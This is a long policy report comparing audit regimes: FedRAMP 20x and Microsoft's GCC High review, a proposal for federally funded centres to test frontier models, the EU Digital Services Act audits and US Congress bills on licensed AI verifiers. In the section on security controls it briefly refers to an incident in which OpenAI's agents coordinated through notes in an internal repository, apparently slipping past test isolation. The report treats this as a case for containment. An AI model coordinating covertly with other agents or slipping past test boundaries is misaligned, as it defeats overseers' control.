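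A yearly report on a cloud service becomes outdated almost as quickly as one on an AI model, because providers change their software constantly. In March 2025 FedRAMP announced 20x, a new process that replaces much of the written description with Key Security Indicators, security outcomes that software can check repeatedly. The email company in the example could run a program every hour to test whether each connection uses encryption, and give agencies the results in a machine-readable format.

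The first pilot received 26 complete submissions between May and August 2025, but staff finished reviewing only 13 during that phase (FedRAMP, *20x Phase 1 Recap*). A second pilot, for more sensitive data, received 14 qualifying submissions and produced its first authorisations on 6 March 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP opened the process to all providers on 25 June, together with a new set of rules (*Propelling Change*, 2026). It now issues a "certification", a name chosen to avoid confusion with an agency's own authorisation to operate (Davis Wright Tremaine, *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026*, 2026). Four classes, A to D, replace the three earlier security levels.

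Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* says that providers will largely define and justify their own security methods under the new rules, and expects the older Rev5 status to end by the end of 2028. This added freedom brings FedRAMP somewhat closer to the state AI laws, under which developers write their own frameworks. Unlike those laws, FedRAMP still sets the outcomes, so a provider can choose how to encrypt data but not whether to.

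Assessors have to do more technical work as a result. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires them to verify that a provider has installed the safeguards it describes and to validate that those safeguards achieve the intended result. They must inspect the safeguards, including the underlying code where appropriate, and may not rely only on documents or screenshots. Direct inspection matters because an automated check can repeat the same error every hour. If the email company's program tests 40 connections and its engineers forgot to list a 41st, the program will report that every connection is encrypted even while the 41st leaks data.

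There is no longer a separate assessment report. The assessor gives summaries to the provider, which includes them in its own security record, and the assessor must check that the provider didn't alter them inappropriately. Agencies get a single record that is easier to keep up to date, but the provider being assessed controls it.

AI companies are among the main users of 20x. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the AI search company Perplexity became the first to earn a full Class C certification, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini for Government have pilot certifications, and Anthropic has a product among the nearly 100 in process. These certifications assess how well each service protects government data. They don't show that the underlying model can't help someone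 build a weapon, though a buyer could easily mistake a federal security certificate for a judgement on the AI.

Automation also depends on providers reading FedRAMP's messages. FedRAMP (2026) reported that messages it sent providers in late 2025 about an emergency security directive systematically failed to reach them because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. Providers must now receive and answer such messages to keep their certification, and FedRAMP tests them every quarter.

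### Microsoft's missing diagrams

The best-documented failure involves control SC-8, which covers encryption in transit. Microsoft sells GCC High, a set of cloud services, for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified work. The Justice Department authorised GCC High in early 2020 after an assessor and the department itself had reviewed it, and the product reached FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for diagrams showing where Microsoft encrypted data as it moved between servers. ProPublica obtained internal records and interviewed seven current and former government employees and contractors. It found that the reviewers never received diagrams with enough detail, even for the email service they had chosen as a starting point.

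Microsoft had hired and paid the assessors, first Coalfire and then Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both firms privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from the company. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share in confidence any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports. This confidential channel revealed problems, but an agency that read only the official report would not have learned of them. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and stands by its assessment. FedRAMP placed Kratos on a corrective action plan.

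FedRAMP ended its review of GCC High in October 2023, after 480 hours and 18 technical sessions. A new director restarted it in 2024 with a different team, which finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless authorised GCC High on 26 December 2024, with a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks. FedRAMP's rules had let agencies use the product during the review, and the team concluded that refusing authorisation would disrupt too many of them.

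Microsoft says it gave FedRAMP comprehensive documentation and that no standard existed for the diagrams. The point about the missing standard is fair, although FedRAMP's reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such detail. Microsoft's representative, John Bergin, also argued that if FedRAMP approves the assessors, it should accept their findings or take up its complaints with them. This argument is weaker, because accreditation shows that a firm can do good work, but the firm may still be reluctant to criticise a client that could replace it.

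GSA told ProPublica that the payment system creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. But FedRAMP's need for a confidential channel suggests that assessors did not feel free to criticise their clients openly. For AI audits, when the decision is made may matter as much as who pays. By the time FedRAMP's own experts reached a firm conclusion, the government depended on the product. A regulator that audits an AI model after millions of people have started using it would face the same pressure.

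### Federally funded centres as assessors of frontier models

Mingyan (Iris) Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026) proposes a FedRAMP-style division of roles for the voluntary federal review of models with advanced hacking ability under Executive Order 14409. It objects that the NSA both sets the classified threshold for covered frontier models and decides which models exceed it. The agency could delay a harmless model or miss a dangerous one, and no outside body could correct the mistake.

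The objection slightly overstates the NSA's role, since the Treasury and CISA also help set the threshold. But the think tank IAPS reads the order as leaving the designation of each model to the Director of the NSA, who would apply a test the agency helped write.

Liu's solution is to give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2026) describes these as contractor-run institutions that depend on federal support and have a long-term relationship with their sponsoring agency. Liu names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

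The agencies named in the order would still write the classified tests. When a developer volunteered a model, the Defense Department would assign it to a centre, and the developer would give that centre access directly. The centre would run the tests in an isolated environment, keep full logs and send the government a classified report on its methods, results and limitations. It would rate the model against each standard as "exceeds threshold", "does not exceed threshold" or "undetermined". The NSA Director would then make the final decision.

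The "undetermined" option is good because it lets testers admit that a low score is inconclusive. Testers would certainly be short of time. Under the proposal, 20 to 30 staff-years would cover an expected 15 to 30 evaluations a year, or roughly one staff-year per model. To fit that into the order's 30 days, about twelve people would have to work full-time on each model.

The Federation of American Scientists estimates the cost at $30–75 million in the first year, or $1–5 million per evaluation, and $20–50 million a year after that. The total would be several times FedRAMP's whole budget, but the work would need less than 1% of the staff-years that Congress allows the Defense Department to buy from such centres. These figures are only starting points, since neither the department nor the centres has made a formal estimate.

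### Whether the centres are independent

The centres' sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so an AI developer can't reward a lenient report with a later contract. This would remove the conflict of interest that damaged the review of GCC High. According to the proposal, the centres also have no stake in the result because they don't make the final decision.

The four centres are much less independent of the government. Agencies that carry out the order sponsor all four, as the proposal acknowledges. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, and the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors the other three. A centre that repeatedly told the NSA Director that the agency's tests were flawed would be criticising part of the department that pays for its work. The proposal describes the centres as "not perfectly insulated" but a significant improvement on the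 present arrangement.

A separate team would probably help, because it would at least leave a record that the NSA had not written. But the Director could overrule that record in secret. FedRAMP authorised GCC High despite its own reviewers' doubts, and the public learned of it only because people leaked the documents or talked to reporters. The government could strengthen the proposal by excluding the centre that the NSA sponsors, also sending each report to an office outside the Defense Department, and requiring the Director to give written reasons for rejecting a finding.

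The proposal considers the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the civilian testing body within NIST, but argues that it has too little money and staff to test so many models within 30 days. The proposal would also keep authority with national security agencies. The research centres' secure facilities and cleared staff are a better reason to prefer them than money, since they would need new funding too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, likewise says that outside assessors may be particularly helpful with specialised or classified subjects.

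### Published criteria for trusted partners

In the second, much cheaper part of the proposal, NIST would consult the NSA, CISA and the public, then publish criteria for the trusted partners that receive covered models early. Drafting the criteria would cost about $2.5 million, and revising them less than $1 million a year. Applicants might have to show that they contribute to critical infrastructure, have a specific use for the model, can keep it secure and will log how they use it. A business relationship with the developer would not disqualify an applicant, but it couldn't be the reason the applicant was chosen.

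The proposal cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, an earlier CISA partnership with industry that never published clear membership criteria. Its first members were mostly large technology and security companies, and CISA's advisory committee later asked for more transparency about how to join. Published criteria would let a rural hospital group see what it lacked and apply again.

One suggested criterion would require a partner's commercial advantage from early access to "match" the benefit to infrastructure security. This would be hard to apply because there is no common unit for comparing a bank's profit with a safer power grid. NIST could instead require partners to share any flaws they find, and officials could check whether they do.

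### Security controls that carry over to AI developers

An AI developer runs servers, employs engineers and stores valuable files, so most of NIST's catalogue already applies to it. NIST has proposed adapting the catalogue through overlays, which select existing controls and adjust them for a particular technology. In an August 2025 concept paper, it outlined overlays for using generative AI, using predictive AI, running a single AI agent, running several agents together, and developing AI. An assessor who already tests access controls for FedRAMP could learn the overlay for developers instead of a whole new standard.

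| Kind of control in SP 800-53 | What an assessor could check at an AI developer | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Who can copy the weights of an unreleased model | Whether someone with permission will steal them |
| Configuration management | Whether customers received the version that the developer tested | Whether the tests found every dangerous ability |
| Audit logging | Whether logs record every action by the company's AI agents | Whether anyone will recognise a harmful pattern in them |
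| Boundary protection | Whether a test environment has a route to the internet | Whether a capable model can find an unknown flaw and create one |
| Supply-chain protection | Where training data came from and who could alter it | Whether hidden instructions in the data changed the model |

These controls could have helped against the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through notes in an internal software repository. A rule against shared storage between test runs would have been easy to write and check. Such controls limit the damage a model can do even if nobody has measured its abilities correctly.

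Reusing assessments would also help, because California, New York, Illinois and the EU all ask large developers about the security of model weights, and one accredited assessment could serve all four. But any mistakes in a shared assessment would reach every regulator that relies on it. The Justice Department's authorisation of GCC High, for example, encouraged other agencies to adopt the service. Regulators that share an audit should therefore also share any later corrections and keep the power to test the results themselves.

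### Why capability is harder to certify than configuration

An assessor can often check a server's settings completely. For example, a program can test all 4,000 of a company's connections for encryption. FedRAMP advises assessors to use complete automated checks where they answer the question, and samples where a full review is impossible or adds little. Nobody can try every instruction a user might give an AI model, so a test of its abilities is always a sample, and the cases that matter most may be rare.

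Suppose a model produces a working cyberattack once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who makes 500 attempts has about a 61% chance (0.999^500) of seeing no successes. Criminals who make 10,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed at least once. The tester could run more attempts, but they would still cover only the methods the testing team thought of.

Software can also detect when somebody changes a server's configuration. But a user can make a model more capable without changing its weights, for instance by connecting it to a new tool, so a certificate of low capability could become false without the developer doing anything an automated check would detect.

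Assessors also need an agreed pass mark. They can check whether a connection uses approved encryption, but experts disagree about how much help with a cyberattack is too much for a model to give, and the answer depends partly on what attackers can already do without it. Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the facts about a frontier system's safety require expert interpretation. An accredited assessor could certify that a developer ran a particular test on a particular version and report the score. Whoever sets the threshold would decide whether that score is acceptable, just as the agency that signs a FedRAMP authorization decides whether to accept the risk.

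## The EU Digital Services Act: audits of designated platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly independent audits of any online platform or search engine that reaches about a tenth of the EU's population, whereas FedRAMP applies only to companies that choose to sell cloud services to the US government. Auditors have completed two rounds of DSA audits since 2024 and part of a third, so the DSA has a longer audit record than any law on auditing AI developers.

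A designated company must identify and reduce "systemic risks" from its service, including the spread of illegal content, harm to children and damage to elections or public health. The European Commission supervises these companies and can fine them up to 6% of their annual worldwide turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

### Counting to 45 million

The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, averaged over six months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Each company must publish its own figure, and the Commission normally starts from that. Amazon announced on 17 February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million users, and the Commission sent it preliminary findings five days later, according to the judgment in *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). If a figure looks too low, the Commission can ask how the company calculated it or rely on other information.

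Zalando, a German fashion retailer, disputed its user count in court. It sells its own stock and also hosts other sellers, but only the hosting makes it an online platform under the DSA. Zalando argued that only about 30 million of the site's more than 83 million monthly users counted, an estimate based on the value of the outside sellers' sales. Its product pages looked the same whoever the seller was, and shoppers learned the seller's identity only after a step such as choosing a size. Because Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information, the EU's General Court let the Commission count them all, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (2025).

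The ruling is sensible because many people look at shoes without buying them, so sales are a poor measure of a seller's reach. It also gives companies a reason to keep better records, since a company that can't separate its users gets the higher count. Zalando told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common counting method led to "an incoherent, uneven application of the law".

Zalando and Amazon both lost in the General Court and have appealed to the Court of Justice. In October 2026 the General Court rejected another challenge, from the pornography site Stripchat, whose designation the Commission had already dropped. Going to court doesn't necessarily postpone a company's duties. Amazon won permission to delay publishing information about its advertisers during its case, but Peers reports that the Court of Justice overturned that decision.

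The most recent designations were undisputed at the time. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox after each declared at least 45 million users, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, reports 159.1 million users for ChatGPT, 57.2 million for Reddit and 46.6 million for Roblox. Roblox was less than 4% above the threshold, so a slightly different way of counting might have kept it below.

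### The rules for auditors

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the company chooses and pays its auditor. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It may not audit the same company under the DSA for more than ten years in a row, or accept a fee that depends on the result.

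The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out who may audit a platform. Providing consultancy, staff training, software development or content moderation can disqualify an auditor, but the firm that audits the company's accounts remains eligible. The company itself checks whether its auditor is independent and competent. The next year's audit has to review the choice of auditor, though the same firm may carry out that audit if it explains how it stayed objective.

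Auditors get much wider access than the Illinois AI law guarantees. Before the audit begins, the company must describe its internal controls, decision-making and algorithms. It must then give the auditor all necessary data, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, computer systems and test environments. It may not interfere with the auditor's methods or choice of samples.

The auditor must reach a "reasonable" level of assurance, which the regulation defines as high but not absolute. An auditor with reasonable doubts about the company's information must run its own tests. For an algorithm, these might include trying to provoke unwanted behavior in a simulated environment.

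The auditor rates the company's compliance with each duty as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 60 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance must explain why.

The company must publish the report within three months of the audit's completion, according to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. It may remove confidential information from the public version but must give the Commission the full text. If the opinion isn't fully positive, the auditor also makes recommendations. The company then has a month to write an "audit implementation report" explaining how it will follow them or why it won't.

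### Two complete rounds

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds of audits. KPMG is itself one of the main DSA auditors. The percentages in the table leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion.

| | First round (late 2024) | Second round (late 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published reports | 19 | 23 |
| Overall opinion: positive | 0 | 1 |
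| Overall opinion: positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Overall opinion: negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Conclusions on single duties: positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Conclusions on single duties: negative | 11% | 6% |

In a separate article, KPMG counts 18 negative opinions in the first round. That total probably includes the two services with no overall opinion, because Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that every first-round report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions.

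A platform with a 6% chance of failing each of 60 duties, independently of the others, would have only about a 2% chance (0.94^60) of avoiding a negative overall opinion. KPMG's article also uses "negative" for both adverse and qualified opinions. In ordinary auditing, an adverse opinion means the company broadly failed, while a qualified opinion means it passed apart from specific problems. Readers therefore need the conclusions on each duty to know how well a platform did.

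In the second round, the duty platforms failed most often was a procedural one, to promptly tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how they can challenge the decision. Auditors gave 43% of the platforms a negative conclusion on this duty, up from 15% a year earlier. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to 23%, the highest share of any service. Only Stripchat received a fully positive opinion.

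Temu and the pornography site XNXX had not published an audit report by December 2025, but they may not have been late. Temu's duties began about four months after its designation on 31 May 2024. The auditor then had a year to finish the audit, and Temu had three more months to publish the report, so its deadline would have been around January 2026.

### When auditors declined to conclude

Auditors were least willing to judge the law's central duties. In the second round, they gave 87% of services a positive conclusion on the duty to keep risk assessment documents. On the duty to identify and assess risks, they gave 32% a positive conclusion, 45% a positive one with comments and 5% a negative one. They reached no conclusion for the other 18%, mainly because the Commission was already investigating those platforms.

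In the first round of audits, auditors gave no conclusion on the risk duties of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They were following guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry coalition that includes EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the group advised auditors in many cases not to conclude on a duty that the Commission was investigating.

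The auditors say they withhold conclusions because the Commission may have important evidence they haven't seen. Albert suspects that they also worry about legal liability if the Commission later contradicts them. The lawyer Daniel Holznagel has argued that the legal basis for withholding conclusions is doubtful. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

The auditors' concern is reasonable, but it doesn't justify silence. The regulation asks for a conclusion based on sufficient evidence, and an auditor with wide access to a company may have enough, regardless of what evidence the Commission holds. An auditor without enough evidence could still publish the facts it found and leave the legal question open. Under current practice, the public learns the least from an audit where the Commission already has reason for concern.

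KPMG, AliExpress's first auditor, declined to conclude whether the company had met its risk duties. The Commission later fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026). The audit may still have helped officials, who could read the full report, but it gave the public no conclusion about how well AliExpress was managing its risks.

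### How X changed its auditor

FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), was less cautious. It did not follow the industry group's guidance, and it examined X's risk duties even though the Commission had been investigating them since December 2023. It was the only first-round auditor to reach negative conclusions on those duties.

FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the data risks but did not provide it. FTI also criticised X for counting its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under the policy, more borderline posts stay online but reach fewer people, and leaving them up could also create risks.

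X declined to follow the recommendations, arguing that the rules were uncertain and that the Commission might reach different conclusions from FTI's. For the second round it hired BDO, which withheld its conclusions wherever the Commission was investigating. BDO reached no negative conclusion on any single duty, but according to KPMG it still gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram, faced with the same problem, gave no overall opinion.

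On 5 December 2025, about a week after the second-round reports came out, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. Among other failings, X's public archive of advertisements lacked essential data and was hard to access. The Commission had been investigating X's compliance with these duties since 2023, so an auditor following BDO's approach would not have reached a conclusion on them. FTI's negative findings concerned different duties, on which the Commission had not yet decided, so the fine neither confirms nor refutes them.

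Changing auditors isn't improper in itself, and some EU audit rules require it to keep auditors from becoming too close to their clients. But only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the first two rounds, and X replaced its critical auditor with one it could expect to withhold judgement. Albert asks whether platforms have already captured the audit system. One case doesn't establish that, but the rules don't stop other platforms from replacing critical auditors in the same way.

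### Benchmarks written by the platforms

Auditors must base their criteria on the benchmarks the company uses to monitor its own compliance. If the company meets weak benchmarks, the auditor can criticise them, but under the regulation's preamble, the conclusion should then be "positive with comments". The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists these platform-defined benchmarks among the more useful disclosures in the first reports, because outsiders could not see them before.

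The regulation requires auditors to assess whether the company identified its risks appropriately and whether its safeguards are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", including by comparing the risks before and after each safeguard. An auditor that did this rigorously could reject a weak benchmark.

In the first round, most auditors did not go that far. Albert, who reviewed all 19 reports, found that they mainly checked whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. Platforms must assess risks before launching a feature that is likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, for example, recommended clearer internal policies on when to do this. They did not say whether any particular feature should have had an assessment, which would have required them to decide what counts as critical.

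KPMG agrees that the risk duties are broad and subjective, and says that auditors and platforms need more guidance. The Commission provided some in July 2025, when it published guidelines on protecting minors. According to Scott and Jahangir, most companies now compare their practices with these guidelines.

An auditor can more easily challenge a company's reasoning when outside guidelines are available. In the third round, Pornhub again refused to introduce age verification across its site, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument and found Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row. Some platforms had not published their third-round reports by 1 December 2026, so there are no totals for that round.

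### Few firms and little visible evidence

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. A small number of firms can share methods and produce comparable reports, but when they take the same position, as they did on open investigations, it affects almost every platform. The regulation lets several organisations share an audit and subcontract specialist work, which is meant to widen the market.

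Outsiders also struggle to check the auditors' work. Albert writes that researchers found the descriptions of methods and evidence in the first reports too vague to follow. In the second round, KPMG found that auditors still disclosed their testing methods inconsistently. Even when auditors describe their evidence well, redaction can hide it.

Most of the evidence comes from the companies. Zornetta (2026) notes in *Beyond Self-Reporting* that critics have often questioned whether platforms' data is complete and have long called for ways to verify it. Auditors can inspect systems directly, so an auditor that relies mainly on the company's documents verifies less than the law allows.

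The Commission's regulation describes audits as "one among several sources of information", and the Commission never intended them to settle whether a platform complies. By January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information, which led to 15 investigations, and had accepted binding commitments in two cases. Officials can therefore act without an auditor's finding, as they did against AliExpress. But if the Commission wants audits to alert it to problems early, as the regulation's preamble says, it should tell auditors whether they may keep withholding conclusions.

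### ChatGPT's first audit

OpenAI's duties under these rules begin in January 2027, and the auditor must finish the first report within a year of that date. OpenAI would then have until about spring 2028 to publish it.

The audit's scope is uncertain. OpenAI declared 159.1 million users for ChatGPT's search function, but many conversations don't involve a web search. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service. But they argue that ChatGPT's chat function could count as a "related system", whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. Even if it doesn't, they say, the risk assessment should consider how the model's design, including its training data and the way it ranks and cites sources, affects search results.

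The 2024 regulation already mentions chat functions based on large language models. An auditor should first examine the company's controls on these functions and then choose tests based on how strong the controls are. If they are weak or incomplete, the auditor should combine several methods, including tests of the system itself.

Another benefit of the designation, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, is that approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks and judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate. AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could examine a risk that OpenAI's auditor had covered only briefly, and OpenAI would not choose or pay them.

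## Bills in the US Congress: audits and licensed verifiers

None of the federal proposals to audit frontier developers is law. Four were under discussion in early December 2026, and all would put the Commerce Department in charge of oversight. Any that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to start again in a new Congress that Democrats control.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act in June. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes it as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that lawmakers circulate for comment. They have still not introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Instead, they introduced its frontier model provisions in July as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House sent to its Energy and Commerce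 Committee (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, Targeted News Service reported. That day three other representatives announced another proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Their proposal is now a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Senator Adam Schiff has since introduced the MONITOR Act.

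| | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million; most duties start at $500 million | Models above 10^26 operations; most duties also depend on revenue and spending | Advanced AI models | Frontier models |
| Who assesses | Private verifiers with a government licence | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Private verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
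| Can the government stop a model? | Courts can order a developer to comply with the act | Yes, if the risk is imminent | Yes, because release requires approval | Yes, if the model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Blocked for three years | Blocked in the July text but not in the revision | Not blocked | Not blocked |

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three newest texts but gives no numerical thresholds for MONITOR or SAFE AI. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives the most detail on how federal audits could work.

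### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the states' compute threshold of 10^26 operations and adds tests for revenue and AI development spending. Both tests cover the previous 36 months and include affiliates. A large frontier developer has had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The four imaginary companies below have all trained a model above the compute threshold.

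| Company | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer | Transparency and incident reports |
| B | $900 million | $4 billion | Large | Also a frontier AI framework, registration and a yearly audit |
| C | $4 billion | $40 billion | Large | Same as B |
| D | $30 billion | $50 billion | Very large | Also a licensed verifier |

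The federal test covers some developers that the state tests miss. Company B, for example, earns an average of $300 million a year, too little to count as large in California, New York or Illinois. But Company A would not need an audit despite spending $3 billion, and Company C would not need a licensed verifier despite spending four times the threshold. Removing the revenue tests would cover both companies and would hardly affect universities or small firms, because few of them could spend $1 billion on AI.

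The bill counts spending on training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for it. This leaves less room to argue about what counts as research, though a company would still have to divide the cost of chips it also uses to serve customers.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise any of these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to review them at least every two years, taking better algorithms and hardware into account. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, but only Congress could do that. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

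### The yearly compliance audit

Starting one year after the bill became law, each large developer would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework. The clause closely matches the one in Illinois, and neither requires the auditor to have a licence. The federal audit is narrower in that it covers only the framework and not the developer's transparency reports.

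The federal version is stronger in other respects. The auditor could demand access to staff and computer systems as well as documents. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company might no longer be able to pass its audit by promising only one day of testing and then doing it. A developer that redacted a published report would have to send the Under Secretary the full version, but the audit clause mentions only redacted copies. The drafters should resolve this conflict.

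The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that went without an audit for 100 days could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Smaller frontier developers would also face penalties for failing to publish their transparency reports, whereas the state laws do not penalize them for this.

The bill also counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt. If the unreleased model in the Hugging Face attack was above the compute threshold, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within 72 hours.

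### What a licensed verifier does

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the government licenses and oversees. The verifier, unlike a compliance auditor, would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models that the developer uses only internally.

The verifier's standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This could permit a lot of danger. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, an expected loss of $10 billion. On a simple reading, anticipated benefits of $20 billion would make that risk acceptable. The definition doesn't specify how to estimate the benefits or whether they must reach the people at risk.

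To get a licence, an organisation would send the Under Secretary a plan describing its tests, its staff and subcontractors, how it would prescribe corrections, and how it would keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could approve the plan only after finding every part of it adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Panels of experts on particular risks could advise on the decision.

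The verifier would then assess the developer continuously and report at least every six months:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate the findings before officials see them.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will carry out the recommended corrections.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
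4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the Under Secretary that opinion with a summary of the findings, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The verifier could demand unredacted records, interviews and access to systems. The developer could impose only narrow security rules, and the report would have to describe any important limit on access. If new evidence overturned an earlier conclusion, the verifier would have seven days to issue a supplementary report. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

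The bill sets no specific penalty for a developer that rejects the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary would learn that the verifier considered the response inadequate, but the developer could keep the model in use unless the regulations required more.

### Emergency orders

A verifier would have no power to stop a model, but it would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only after a new finding. These orders would normally also cover fine-tuned versions and later models trained largely on the original's output, so a developer could not avoid an order through distillation. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation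 could bring up to ten years in prison.

The trigger is broader than the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk requires only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. A Secretary could argue that a model already meets this test if it can substantially help with a biological weapon, even if nobody plans to use it that way.

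Developers would at least get procedures that Anthropic lacked when the government restricted its models in June. The Secretary would have to give reasons, rule on any hearing request within 30 days, and prove the case at the hearing. A federal court could review a final order. This process would also become the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as espionage.

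### Payment, loss of licence and immunity

The developer would choose and hire its verifier. The bill explicitly forbids compliance auditors to accept fees that depend on their findings, but it has no such explicit ban for verifiers. It leaves their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's regulations, which must require verifiers to disclose their sources of income. Disclosure would help, but a firm that gets most of its income from an industry can hardly be fully independent of it.

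The Under Secretary would have to revoke a verifier's licence if its plan was misleading, its methods had become obsolete or it had lost its independence. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the acceptable level of safety, unless it had found the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a good reason to report problems, even to clients that don't want to hear about them.

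Licensed verifiers would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model they had assessed. People could sue only over death or serious injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A verifier whose careless report preceded a $5 billion cyberattack might lose its licence but would not be liable for the victims' losses.

Some liability protection is reasonable, because a firm with 30 employees could not pay the damages from a disaster and might otherwise refuse to assess the riskiest models. A cap on damages would provide that protection while still making a careless firm pay damages up to the cap.

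The July text gives developers no immunity for passing an assessment. A developer protected from lawsuits would have less reason to go beyond the verifier's minimum. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a similar point about another blueprint for private assessors, arguing that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, would give a developer's other duties consequences.

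### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

Supporters think private firms can keep up with AI better than legislators can. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Private firms can pay more than the government for scarce experts and replace an outdated test without waiting for a new regulation.

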